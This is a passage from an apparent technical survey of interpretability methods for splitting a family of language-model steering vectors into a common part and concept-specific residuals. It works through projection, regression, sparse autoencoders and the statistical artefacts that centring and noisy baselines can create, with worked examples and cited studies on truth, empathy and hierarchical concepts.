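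Subtracting the mean also no longer cleanly separates the common part from the concept-specific parts. The residuals become (0, 2, 0), (2, −1, 1) and (−2, −1, −1). Steering with the second would still add some of the common feature, and steering with the third would suppress it. An experimenter who assumed the third residual was a pure concept direction would misread the result.

Projection solves this. Let ĉ be the mean rescaled to length 1, and remove each member's own amount:

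r_i = v_i − (v_i·ĉ)ĉ

This gives (0, 2, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) again. However, projection also removes differences in amount when they are part of the concept. If rage differs from annoyance mainly in intensity, and intensity lies along ĉ, the projected residuals for the two will be similar.

The four emotion directions that Kuli built for the speech model Moshi contain very unequal amounts of the common part. At layer 24, three of them had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the first singular vector, up to sign, but "sad" had only 0.245. Subtracting one average from all four would remove far too much of that direction from "sad".

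### Removing only a fraction

Complete removal is one end of a range. For a unit vector s, the formula

v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v·s)s

keeps a fraction β of the shared component. Setting β = 1 leaves the vector alone, and β = 0 removes the component entirely. Kuli used this formula on the Moshi vectors, with results that belong to the section on emotions. The direction s must have length 1, or the formula subtracts the wrong amount.

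Applied to the original three vectors, with s as the x axis, it gives:

| β | v₂ becomes | Its length | Cosine of v₁ and v₂ | Cosine of v₂ and v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1, 1) | 3.32 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, −1, 1) | 2.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0 | (0, −1, 1) | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

The cosines fall at different rates, so no single β makes all the members independent. At β = 0.5, v₁ and v₂ are almost at right angles, but v₂ and v₃ still overlap heavily. The negative cosine at β = 0 needs careful interpretation because removing a mean can force cosines below zero, as the next section explains.

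The vector also gets shorter as β falls, so the versions need rescaling to the same length before a steering test. Testing a range of β values can reveal a gradual change that comparing only the two ends would miss.

### Residualising each vector on the others

The methods so far remove one shared direction. A stricter procedure removes from each vector everything that the other members could reproduce in combination. For member i:

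1. Take the other n − 1 vectors and compute unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, that span the same space.
2. Subtract the projections: r_i = v_i − (v_i·q₁)q₁ − (v_i·q₂)q₂ − …

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses the same algebra to remove neutral-text components, which are replaced here by the family's own members. Without the first step, projecting out overlapping vectors all at once would subtract their shared part more than once.

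In the original example, the results are (0.9, 2.7, 0) for v₁, (0.38, −0.57, 1.72) for v₂ and (0.38, −0.57, −1.72) for v₃. v₁ keeps 62 per cent of its squared length, while v₂ and v₃ keep 31 per cent each because they resemble each other and each loses what it shares with the other. The remaining part of v₂ lies mainly in the z direction, which distinguishes it from v₃.

There is no single c, because the part removed differs from member to member. The result also depends heavily on which concepts are in the family. Adding "furious" to a family that contains "angry" would remove most of the content from both vectors, and in a family of 171 emotions, each vector must be at right angles to the 170 others.

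Residualising each vector on all the others doesn't work after centring. Centred residuals add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the rest, and residualising it on the others leaves nothing. A computer will return tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros. If the next step rescales every vector to a standard length, it will turn those errors into a meaningless direction that looks like an ordinary steering vector.

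In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a more selective form of repeated projection. They first train a linear classifier to separate true from false statements in all their domains together, such as logic, fiction and ethics. They project its direction out of the activations and train another classifier on what is left, repeating this to collect several general directions. Then they do the same for each domain separately. The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and up to 1.00 on an insider-trading test. They also found directions that only some of the domains shared, which a split into one common part and n residuals would miss. After removing these and the general directions, they found directions that worked well in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

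### Regression on known labels

Sometimes the experimenter already knows how the members ought to differ. Emotions have published ratings for pleasantness and arousal, for example. Regression uses such labels directly. With one label x_i per member, the model is

v_i = c + x_i b + e_i

where b is the direction associated with the label and e_i is whatever the label leaves unexplained. If the labels average to zero, least squares gives the family mean for c and

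b = Σ x_i v_i / Σ x_i²

If the labels in the original example are 2, −1 and −1, a single regression gives the common part c as (3, 0, 0), the shared axis b as (0, 1, 0), and the unexplained parts as (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1).

The labels need centring. If the same three members had uncentred ratings of 5, 2 and 2, the direction b would be unchanged, but c would become (3, −3, 0). This c is the model's prediction for an imaginary member with a rating of zero, and it isn't common to the family in any useful sense.

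Work on truth directions supplied an early use of this idea. Classifiers trained on the activations of true and false affirmative statements often failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

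a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic. The general direction t_G points from false to true whatever the wording. The polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation.

Subtracting false from true gives 2t_G + 2t_P for affirmative statements and 2t_G − 2t_P for negated ones. These two vectors form a family whose mean, 2t_G, is the common part and whose residuals are ±2t_P. With balanced data, the regression and the family mean therefore give the same split. Regression is more useful when the data are unbalanced, the labels come in degrees, or several labels overlap.

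*Truth is Universal* reports that a lie detector using both directions reached 95 per cent accuracy on more realistic lies, against 79 per cent for logistic regression. Vicidomini's later measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B show why the split helps. They use a score that is 1 when all true statements rank above all false ones, 0.5 for chance and 0 when the ranking is perfectly reversed. A direction fitted on affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G scored 0.954.

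Later work has narrowed the claim that this structure is universal. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in Llama models of several sizes. They found consistent truth directions in only some of the models, and these were stronger in the more capable models. The negative cosine that Vicidomini found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fits that pattern.

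The proportions of the common and concept-specific parts in a family of vectors may also be quite different a few layers later. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage.

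Researchers disagree most sharply over whether one general direction covers different tasks. Azizian and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that it does not, and found that mixtures of classifiers did not fix the problem. Ying and colleagues reply that a general direction may exist even when classifiers fail to transfer between tasks, because a classifier trained on one task may not find it. Their own classifiers failed to transfer between some pairs of domains, but one trained on all the domains together did well on each. Low cosines between the vectors in a family are therefore weak evidence against a common part, which may exist but be small relative to the residuals.

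A good fit does not mean that t_G is a basic unit of the model. When asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features, Bürger replied that the tests could not rule this out. The same caution applies to any direction found by regression, because the labels determine what it can represent.

### Sparse dictionaries

A dictionary method represents each vector in the family as a combination of a few entries from a learned list of directions. It drops the assumption that the family has one common part, so one entry might appear in every vector, another in half of them, and a third in only one.

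The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to compress and rebuild a model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of coefficients f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors called biases, and σ sets small and negative values to zero. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed why the coefficients are misleading when a steering vector is fed into an already trained SAE.

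One test applied a sparse autoencoder to a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04. When the input was a vector of zeros, which should contain nothing, the same feature was strongest, with a value of 89.06. The second strongest feature was also the same for both inputs, with values of 36.34 and 35.94. Nearly all of the steering vector's apparent content therefore came from the encoder's bias.

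This happens because steering vectors lack an offset that ordinary activations have. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along the first of those features whatever the text, so training gives the encoder a positive bias of 86.20 to cancel the offset. Subtracting one activation from another removes the offset, which leaves nothing to counteract the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help because it doesn't restore the offset.

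The SAE also misrepresents steering vectors because it can't assign negative coefficients. Among the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the negative examples than on the positive ones, so the steering vector should reduce them, but the SAE gives them coefficients of zero. A reduction in one feature can also appear as an increase in another that points the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues found such a pair, with a cosine of −0.82. They suggested decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients, which keeps the inputs normal and allows negative values.

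Later methods train the dictionary on differences from the start. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and train an autoencoder to rebuild the difference between their activations from as few coefficients as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the true concept directions up to order and scale. The model must represent concepts linearly, and the directions must be linearly independent. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must also, taken together, include changes in every other concept.

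A common part breaks the last condition. If every pair compares an emotional text with a neutral one, emotionality changes in every pair, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will separate it from happiness or anger. Adding pairs that compare one emotion with another should help, because emotionality stays roughly constant in them while the specific emotion changes.

Hiramatsu and colleagues adapted the approach to split steering vectors. Their procedure runs as follows:

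1. Record the activation at every token of the responses in a positive and a negative dataset.
2. For each positive activation, find the negative activation in the same batch with the highest cosine, and subtract it. Matching similar tokens should cancel the token itself and leave the difference in context.
3. Train a small SAE on these differences, with 16 dictionary directions and about 4 active at a time. The decoder has no bias, and nobody centres the data.
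4. Steer the model with each direction on general instructions, and have a second language model describe what changed.
5. Keep the directions that are relevant to the positive dataset, have the described effect on new instructions and don't duplicate one another.

Step 3 uses no decoder bias. Like centring, a bias can absorb whatever is the same in every difference, so without one, the dictionary directions must represent the common part.

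Comparing questions about biomedical research with general instructions yielded four directions in one of the models: cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency as the average similarity between the concepts that one vector brought out on different instructions. Consistency in this setting was 0.205 for the ordinary mean difference and averaged 0.329 for the four directions. The dictionary directions were more consistent on average than the mean difference in seven of eight settings, although the filtering in step 5 explains part of the gain. Subtracting one unwanted direction from a mean-difference vector also changed the model's behaviour in some settings.

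A plain singular value decomposition did about as well on this measure. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with the top 16 singular vectors, average consistency was higher in five of the eight settings. The two methods gave different directions, though, and the SAE's were closer to the content of an unsafe dataset. Allowing more directions gave finer concepts with the SAE but not with the singular vectors.

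Hiramatsu and colleagues split single vectors, but one could extend their method to a family by pooling the differences from all members and averaging each direction's coefficient within each member. A direction with similar averages across members would be a candidate for the common part. Because the coefficients can't be negative, a shared axis such as pleasantness would probably need two directions, one for each end. The method requires thousands of examples and many calls to a language-model judge, and the resulting dictionary varies with the random starting point, the data sample and the chosen number of directions.

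### Mean differences against PCA for a single vector

Several of these procedures can also build a single steering vector from pairs of examples, and for that purpose the evidence favours the mean. Im and Li, who proved that the mean difference minimises squared error, give a simple case where PCA fails. Suppose every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*. The mean difference is then exactly v*, but PCA of the differences cannot identify a direction because identical differences have no variance.

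They also compared the methods on seven behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, using the same layer for all and choosing the strength on separate validation data. The score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the target behaviour.

| Method | Average over seven behaviours | Corrigibility | Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 71.1% | 85.7% | 64.9% |
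| PCA of differences | 53.0% | 64.3% | 36.2% |
| PCA of all activations | 53.0% | 63.9% | 35.9% |
| Linear classifier | 56.2% | 79.5% | 40.3% |

The mean ranked first on all seven. For corrigibility, Im and Li plotted the activations and found that the positive and negative examples differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA chose. PCA picks the direction of largest variation, and most of the variation along that direction came from something other than this difference.

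Part of the theoretical case against PCA applies only to the centred version. If all the differences equal v*, centred PCA fails, but the uncentred first singular vector points exactly along v*. The experiment is therefore evidence against PCA as Im and Li define it, but does not test the uncentred form.

*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a particle-physics network, points out that a mean can hide large effects in individual pairs if they cancel. As an alternative, it tests the Fisher criterion, which looks for a direction that separates the two class means while keeping the spread within each class small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares how well different directions separate positive from negative examples. Separation along the mean difference correlated strongly with separation along a logistic-regression direction,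 but not significantly with separation along the direction from linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the spread of the data.

This doesn't settle how to split a family. Im and Li's proof carries over in one respect, because the family mean is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the members. The mean is therefore the best single replacement for all of them. But a split may allow each member its own amount of the common part, and then the uncentred singular vector fits better. In the example with amounts 3, 5 and 1, the squared error is 16 with the mean and about 7.5 with the singular vector. Variance misleads PCA when the aim is to get from negative to positive examples, but it is what an experimenter wants to find when asking how the members of a family differ.

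### Choosing a method

The family mean is the sensible starting point, because it needs no labels and anyone can reproduce it. Projecting each member onto the mean's direction then gives the amount of that direction it contains. If the amounts are similar, subtracting the mean is enough. If they range from 1 to 5, as in the modified example, it is better to project the direction out of each member and report the amounts with the residuals. If some are negative, the direction behaves at least partly like a shared axis, and the average may describe those members poorly.

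PCA after centring can reveal a shared axis among the residuals. Regression is preferable when ratings or categories exist beforehand, because the experimenter then can't choose an interpretation to fit whichever component turns up. Residualising a vector on the others works for sets of two or three, for instance to remove sycophancy from a warmth vector, but it removes too much when the set is large. A sparse dictionary is worth using when there are thousands of examples and good reason to expect several overlapping parts.

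Researchers who publish a split should state whether they centred the data, whether the vectors had equal lengths and how they fixed the sign. Another group cannot repeat the calculation from the phrase "first principal component" alone.

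## Telling a real common part from an artefact

Before interpreting a split, an experimenter needs to know what the same arithmetic gives for unrelated vectors. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the mean of K such vectors, each of length ℓ, has a squared length of about ℓ²/K. The mean therefore accounts for about 1/K of the family's total squared length, which is 33 per cent for three vectors and 10 per cent for ten. The baseline for the 77 per cent in the earlier three-vector example is 33 per cent, not zero.

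### Negative cosines from centring

Centred residuals add up to zero, so their cosines have to be negative on average. Suppose that all K residuals have length ℓ, and let m be the average cosine over all pairs. Then

0 = |r_1 + … + r_K|² = Kℓ² + K(K − 1)ℓ²m
m = −1/(K − 1)

The proof doesn't depend on anything about the model. The forced average is −1 for two residuals, −0.5 for three, −0.2 for six and −0.006 for 171. If someone centres six emotions and finds that they mildly oppose one another, that isn't evidence about emotions, because centring alone produces it. In a family of 171, the effect is too small to matter.

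In practice the residuals differ in length, even when the original vectors are equally long. The rule then applies to a weighted average, with each pair weighted by the product of its two lengths, and this average is −1/(K − 1) or lower. In the three-vector example it is −0.52. Much of the −0.71 between v₁ and v₂ after complete removal of the common part is therefore an artefact of the arithmetic.

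The useful information is in how the cosines vary around the forced average. If the original vectors are orthogonal and equally long, every pair of residuals has the same cosine, and the residuals point to the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses this arrangement as a design goal for the concepts under one parent. But if anger has a cosine of +0.5 with disgust and −0.7 with joy, that spread is informative, even though the average over all six emotions is still about −0.2.

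Centring also constrains the angle between the residuals and c. The residuals sum to zero, so their dot products with c also sum to zero. The residuals are therefore at right angles to the common part on average, whatever the model represents.

### Residualising and the inverse matrix

Residualising each vector on the others appears to produce a new set of measurements, but the old cosines completely determine the new ones. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine k, and subtract from each its projection onto the other. The dot product of the results is

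(v₁ − kv₂)·(v₂ − kv₁) = k − k − k + k³ = −k(1 − k²)

Each result has a squared length of 1 − k², so the cosine between them is −k. Two vectors that start with a cosine of −0.45 always end with a cosine of +0.45.

For a larger family, arrange the original cosines in a matrix C and compute its inverse, P. Then

cosine of r_i and r_j = P_ij / √(P_ii P_jj)
length of r_i ÷ length of v_i = 1/√P_ii

To see why, we can rescale the vectors to length 1 and combine them into w_i = P_i1 v₁ + P_i2 v₂ + … . This combination has a dot product of 1 with v_i and 0 with all the other vectors. The residual r_i is also at right angles to all the other vectors and lies in the same space, so it points along w_i. The dot product of w_i and w_j is P_ij, which gives both formulas.

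Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built vectors for three ways of showing empathy (emotional reactions, explorations and interpretations) and residualised each on the other two. The table compares the cosines they reported for Llama 3.1 8B with those predicted from the inverse matrix.

| Pair | Original cosine | Entry in the inverse | Predicted new cosine | Reported new cosine |
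|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and explorations | +0.08 | 0.069 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Reactions and interpretations | −0.29 | 0.349 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45 | 0.586 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

The diagonal entries of the inverse predict how much of its length each vector keeps.

| Vector | Diagonal entry | Predicted length ratio | Reported length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
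| Reactions | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Explorations | 1.258 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| Interpretations | 1.365 | 0.856 | 0.855 |

The lengths differ slightly because the published cosines have only two decimal places. The same calculation reproduces the new cosines for the study's two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, to within about 0.01.

Ha and colleagues attribute the sign changes to a substantial component shared by the vectors. The two-vector case shows that the shared component need not be substantial, since any overlap, however small, reverses in the same way. The cosine between reactions and explorations stayed positive only because both vectors oppose interpretations.

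These vectors also have little common part in the sense of c. If we rescale them to equal length, their mean accounts for 19 per cent of their squared length, less than the 33 per cent we would expect from three unrelated vectors. Their overlap is better described as a shared axis, with the interpretations vector pointing towards one end and the other two towards the opposite end.

### The empathy study's steering results

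The three categories come from EPITOME, a framework for scoring replies to people who seek emotional support. In an emotional reaction, the replier expresses warmth or concern. In an interpretation, they show that they understand the person's situation, and in an exploration, they ask about it. A classifier trained on human annotations scores a reply from 0 to 2 in each category.

For each category, Ha and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector from the last-token activations of 100 replies that showed it and 100 that did not. They then added each vector at layer 15 while the models replied to 200 posts. The table gives the average change in all three scores at a strength of 1.

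| Vector added | Model | Reactions | Explorations | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Llama | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.150 |
| | Qwen | +0.100 | +0.115 | 0.000 |
| | Mistral | +0.120 | −0.010 | −0.080 |
| Explorations | Llama | −0.225 | +0.570 | −0.060 |
| | Qwen | −0.015 | +0.120 | −0.020 |
| | Mistral | −0.040 | +0.050 | −0.110 |
| Interpretations | Llama | fell | +0.020 | +0.320 |
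| | Qwen | −0.105 | +0.090 | +0.160 |
| | Mistral | +0.025 | −0.010 | +0.350 |

Every vector raised its own score on every model, but its effects on the other scores were sometimes just as large. On Llama, the reactions vector lowered interpretations by more than it raised reactions. Adding the explorations vector lowered both other scores on all three models, although the changes on Qwen were tiny. The original cosines predicted the sign of many of these effects but not their size. They did not predict the drop in reactions from adding the explorations vector, because those two vectors are almost at right angles. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may take up space in the reply that sympathy would otherwise have filled.

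Ha and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score the same replies. Its scores changed in the same direction as the classifier's for reactions and explorations. For interpretations on Qwen, its scores fell by 0.060, while the classifier's rose by 0.160. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies about 1.8 out of 2 for interpretation, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers then steered Llama with the residualised vectors, after rescaling them to their original lengths.

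| Vector | Original effect on its own score | Effect after residualising | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | +0.080 | +0.105 | 131% |
| Explorations | +0.570 | +0.480 | 84% |
| Interpretations | +0.320 | +0.160 | 50% |

The shares retained are evidence about the model because the cosine matrix does not determine them. They depend on how the model's remaining layers process each new vector and produce text from it, so the effect could have vanished, survived intact or reversed. The new cosines provide no such evidence, since they follow from the original ones.

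The result for interpretations is the most informative. The residual kept 86 per cent of the original vector's length, and even after it was rescaled to the full length, half the effect was gone. If steering effects added up, the removed part would have produced about 57 per cent of the original effect. That part pointed away from reactions and explorations, so the original vector may have raised the interpretation score partly by suppressing sympathy and questions.

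The other two figures are harder to distinguish from chance. When Ha and colleagues repeated the original steering with different random seeds for generating text, the effect ranged from +0.025 to +0.080 for reactions and from +0.420 to +0.570 for explorations. The residualised explorations vector's effect of +0.480 falls within that range, and the 131 per cent for reactions comes from a difference of 0.025. For interpretations, the range was +0.320 to +0.410, well above the +0.160 that remained after residualising. They repeated the steering only on Llama and only with the original vectors.

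Much of the overlap came from the choice of examples. Replies that score high on one category may also differ from the low-scoring ones on the other two. Ha and colleagues therefore selected new groups of Llama examples in which the high and low replies had identical scores on both other categories. Compared with unmatched groups from the same pool, this removed about two thirds of the apparent opposition. The cosine between reactions and interpretations went from −0.395 to −0.124, and the one between explorations and interpretations from −0.406 to −0.137. Steering still had its intended effects, and explorations steering lowered reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12. The check used one seed and included no error ranges for the cosines, but it is better evidence about the source of the overlap than residualising because it changed the data.

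Finally, the study compared the three vectors with the effects of prompts such as "You are a cynical person." These prompts lowered the reactions score by as much as 0.74, but only about 3 per cent of the squared change in average activations lay in the space spanned by the three vectors. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1 per cent, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. A family of vectors built from labelled replies can therefore miss most of the change in activations when the same behaviour arises in another way.

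### A noisy baseline that looks like a common part

Subtracting one neutral average from every concept can create a common part out of sampling error. Suppose that happy, angry, sad and frightened texts do not differ from neutral ones at all. Their true averages are then the same vector μ, but each measured average has its own error: μ + e_i for concept i and μ + e_0 for neutral text. The steering vectors are

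v_i = e_i − e_0

If every sample has the same size, each error has the same expected squared length, N. Independent errors tend to be nearly at right angles in high dimensions, so

v_i·v_j ≈ |e_0|² ≈ N
|v_i|² ≈ |e_i|² + |e_0|² ≈ 2N

The expected cosine is therefore about 0.5. With four such vectors, the first uncentred singular vector points along their sum and accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5 per cent, of their total squared length. An experimenter could easily report this vector as a general emotion direction, although the model in the example doesn't distinguish emotional text from neutral text.

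The size of the neutral sample matters most. With n texts per concept and m neutral texts, the expected cosine is n/(n + m).

| Neutral texts for every 100 texts per concept | Expected cosine with no real difference | Share of squared length in the first component (four vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 200 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 32% |

Four unrelated vectors with no shared baseline would give 25 per cent. These are worst cases, because real concepts usually differ from neutral text, and averages over a thousand stories are much less noisy than averages over twenty. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so individual cosines can scatter widely around the expected value. Still, when vectors share a small neutral sample, a cosine like the 0.69 between "angry" and "happy" speech should be compared with the value expected from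 noise alone, not with zero.

Baseline noise adds |e_0|² to every dot product between two members of the family. An experimenter can estimate this amount by splitting the neutral texts at random into two halves, averaging the activations in each half, and dividing the squared distance between the two averages by 4. If the estimate is small compared with the dot products, the noise is not responsible for the overlap.

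This error affects only c, because the residuals do not depend on a shared baseline.

### Separate samples, split halves and shuffled labels

The most direct remedy is to use a separate neutral sample for each concept. The baseline errors are then independent, so the expected cosine when there is no real difference falls from 0.5 to zero. But if the neutral texts are all polite customer-service replies, every sample will share that politeness, and only neutral texts from another source can reveal the problem.

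A split-half test checks whether the common part is repeatable. It divides each concept's texts into two halves, computes c separately from each half, and takes the cosine of the two results. The cosine should be near 1 for a real common part and near 0 for pure noise. The neutral texts need to be split too. If both halves use the same neutral average, e_0 appears in both versions of c, so four concepts that do not differ from neutral text will still give a cosine of about 0.67.

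Random halves also share anything that runs through the whole dataset, such as a fixed set of topics or speakers, so a component that represents those will pass the test. A stricter test is to compute c from some of the topics or speakers and check it on the others. For text written by a language model, it also helps to use a different model for the second half, since one model may write all its emotional stories in the same style.

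Shuffling labels shows what the procedure produces when the labels carry no information, but which labels to shuffle depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling "happy", "angry" and "sad" among the emotional texts tests the residuals, which should shrink to the level of noise. It can't test the common part c, because the texts are all still emotional and their overall average hardly changes. To test c, the experimenter has to shuffle the labels "emotional" and "neutral", preferably within each topic, and repeat the calculation many times. The real c should be longer than nearly all the shuffled versions.

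### Checking each vector before comparing them

Noise can also hide an overlap. Independent errors in two vectors add to their lengths but not, on average, to their dot product, so the vectors look closer to orthogonal than they are. If the data for one vector is split in half and the vectors computed from the two halves have a cosine of ρ, the vector computed from all the data has a cosine of about √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) with the one that unlimited data would give. At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.82, so two vectors this noisy with a true cosine of 0.6 will show a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.4.

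*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how many examples a stable vector needs. For each of 36 behaviours, it computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations in Llama 2 7B Chat, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

These figures are somewhat too high because each subset is also part of the reference. If the differences were pure noise, a subset of 100 out of 500 would still have a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, with the whole set. A cosine of 0.9 in this test corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100 pairs. That is high enough to show that a direction exists, but small differences between cosines would mean little.

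The number of examples needed also varied with the behaviour. In some datasets, the differences between positive and negative activations all pointed in roughly the same direction. Vectors from these datasets stabilised with fewer examples, produced larger effects and steered fewer prompts in the wrong direction. When the differences were scattered, steering was weak and unreliable. Clear separation between positive and negative activations along the steering direction also predicted successful steering. Both the consistency of the differences and this separation take little compute to measure, so a researcher can identify weak vectors before including them in a family mean.

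Even a stable vector depends on how the prompts are written. The same work built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The vectors differed in direction but performed about equally well (see the next section). When comparing vectors within a family, it is useful to know the cosine between two vectors for the same concept built from different prompt formats. If "angry" from stories and "angry" from dialogues have a cosine of only 0.6, a cosine of 0.5 between "angry" and "happy" is weak evidence of how distinct the two emotions are.

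### When theory predicts a split

These tests can show that a common part is repeatable, but they don't explain why a model would represent a family this way. The most developed theory concerns categories that contain other categories, as "animal" contains "mammal" and "bird". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the requirement that adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird words.

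The geometry follows from how a language model chooses its next word. The model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the final activation. Adding an "animal" vector leaves the balance between "dog" and "parrot" unchanged only if it raises both scores equally, so the two tokens must have the same dot product with it. The same applies to every pair of animal words. If the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" behave as the requirement demands, then

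animal · (mammal − bird) = 0
animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The parent corresponds to c, the children to the members of a family, and "mammal minus animal" to a residual. In this account, each child's vector is the parent's vector plus a part orthogonal to it. For a family of steering vectors, the first equation predicts that every member contains the same amount of c. Centring doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the residuals orthogonal to c only on average.

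Park and colleagues tested the prediction on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They whitened the vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. "Child minus parent" was close to orthogonal to the parent after whitening, but not before. Adding a direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, while the balance between mammals and reptiles changed by only 0.06. This last experiment adds less evidence than it seems to, because no layers follow the intervention, so the change in scores is itself a dot product of the vectors whose geometry is being tested.

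### The criticism from random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that almost any categories would pass these tests. In its experiments, the original code produced the same right angles and simplices for categories filled with unrelated objects. Joy and sadness were also nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Even the output vectors of an untrained model showed the same pattern.

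A small example explains why. Suppose that a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and that whitening has made their vectors exactly orthogonal. Invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" containing only a. If the vector for a category is the average of its tokens, then

blegg · lant = 1/3
blegg · blegg = 1/3

so "lant minus blegg" is at right angles to "blegg", although both categories are meaningless. (The critique adds the three tokens instead of averaging them, in which case this equation fails, but the argument works with averages.) Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal, but random directions in a space that large are nearly so.

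Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that because a parent category's words include its children's, right angles appear even when the output vectors are shuffled among words. They therefore estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its words. In this fair test, the real vectors stayed close to orthogonal while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, which favours a real effect.

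Their other control, which replaces each parent with a random category, is weaker. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a child is nearly orthogonal to a random parent, so the dot product of "child minus parent" with that parent is roughly minus the parent's squared length. If the child and parent vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.7 whatever the model has learned.

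Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation between these positions. Words close in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. From this alone, they derive a geometry in which the largest components separate broad groups, such as plants from animals, and later components separate finer ones. Gemma's output vectors matched this prediction better than two shuffled versions did, one with words shuffled across the whole vocabulary and a stricter one with words shuffled only within each tree. The co-occurrence model also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and "child minus parent". The hierarchy is therefore present in the vectors, but it could come from word statistics without a special mechanism for categories.

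Steering usually takes place in the middle layers, where the evidence is thinner. Park and colleagues say that their whitening method works only at the final layer. Nava and Wyart found a much weaker version of the same pattern in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that parent–child relations can be recovered from internal activations in four models, and that intervening on them changes the next word. The relevant subspace had roughly 150 to 250 dimensions and was largely different from one domain to another, so a single vector c would capture only a small part of it.

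*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that child vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with their parents. After the parent was subtracted, the children were nearly orthogonal to it, and siblings had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other. Both results after subtraction could be artefacts. If a parent vector is the average of its children, subtracting it is enough to make the children orthogonal to it on average, and to give siblings in a family of four a cosine of −0.33. The same figures would be much stronger evidence of a real common part if the parent vector were estimated from separate text.

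Emotions and personality traits do not form as neat a hierarchy as animals do. The theory does not establish that a model represents "emotional" as the parent of "happy" and "angry", though treating it as the parent is reasonable. The theory does give a testable prediction that each emotion should contain a similar amount of c, and that adding c should strengthen emotion without favouring one over another.

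### Checklist

1. Compare the share of squared length in the mean with 1/K, and the average cosine between residuals with −1/(K − 1).
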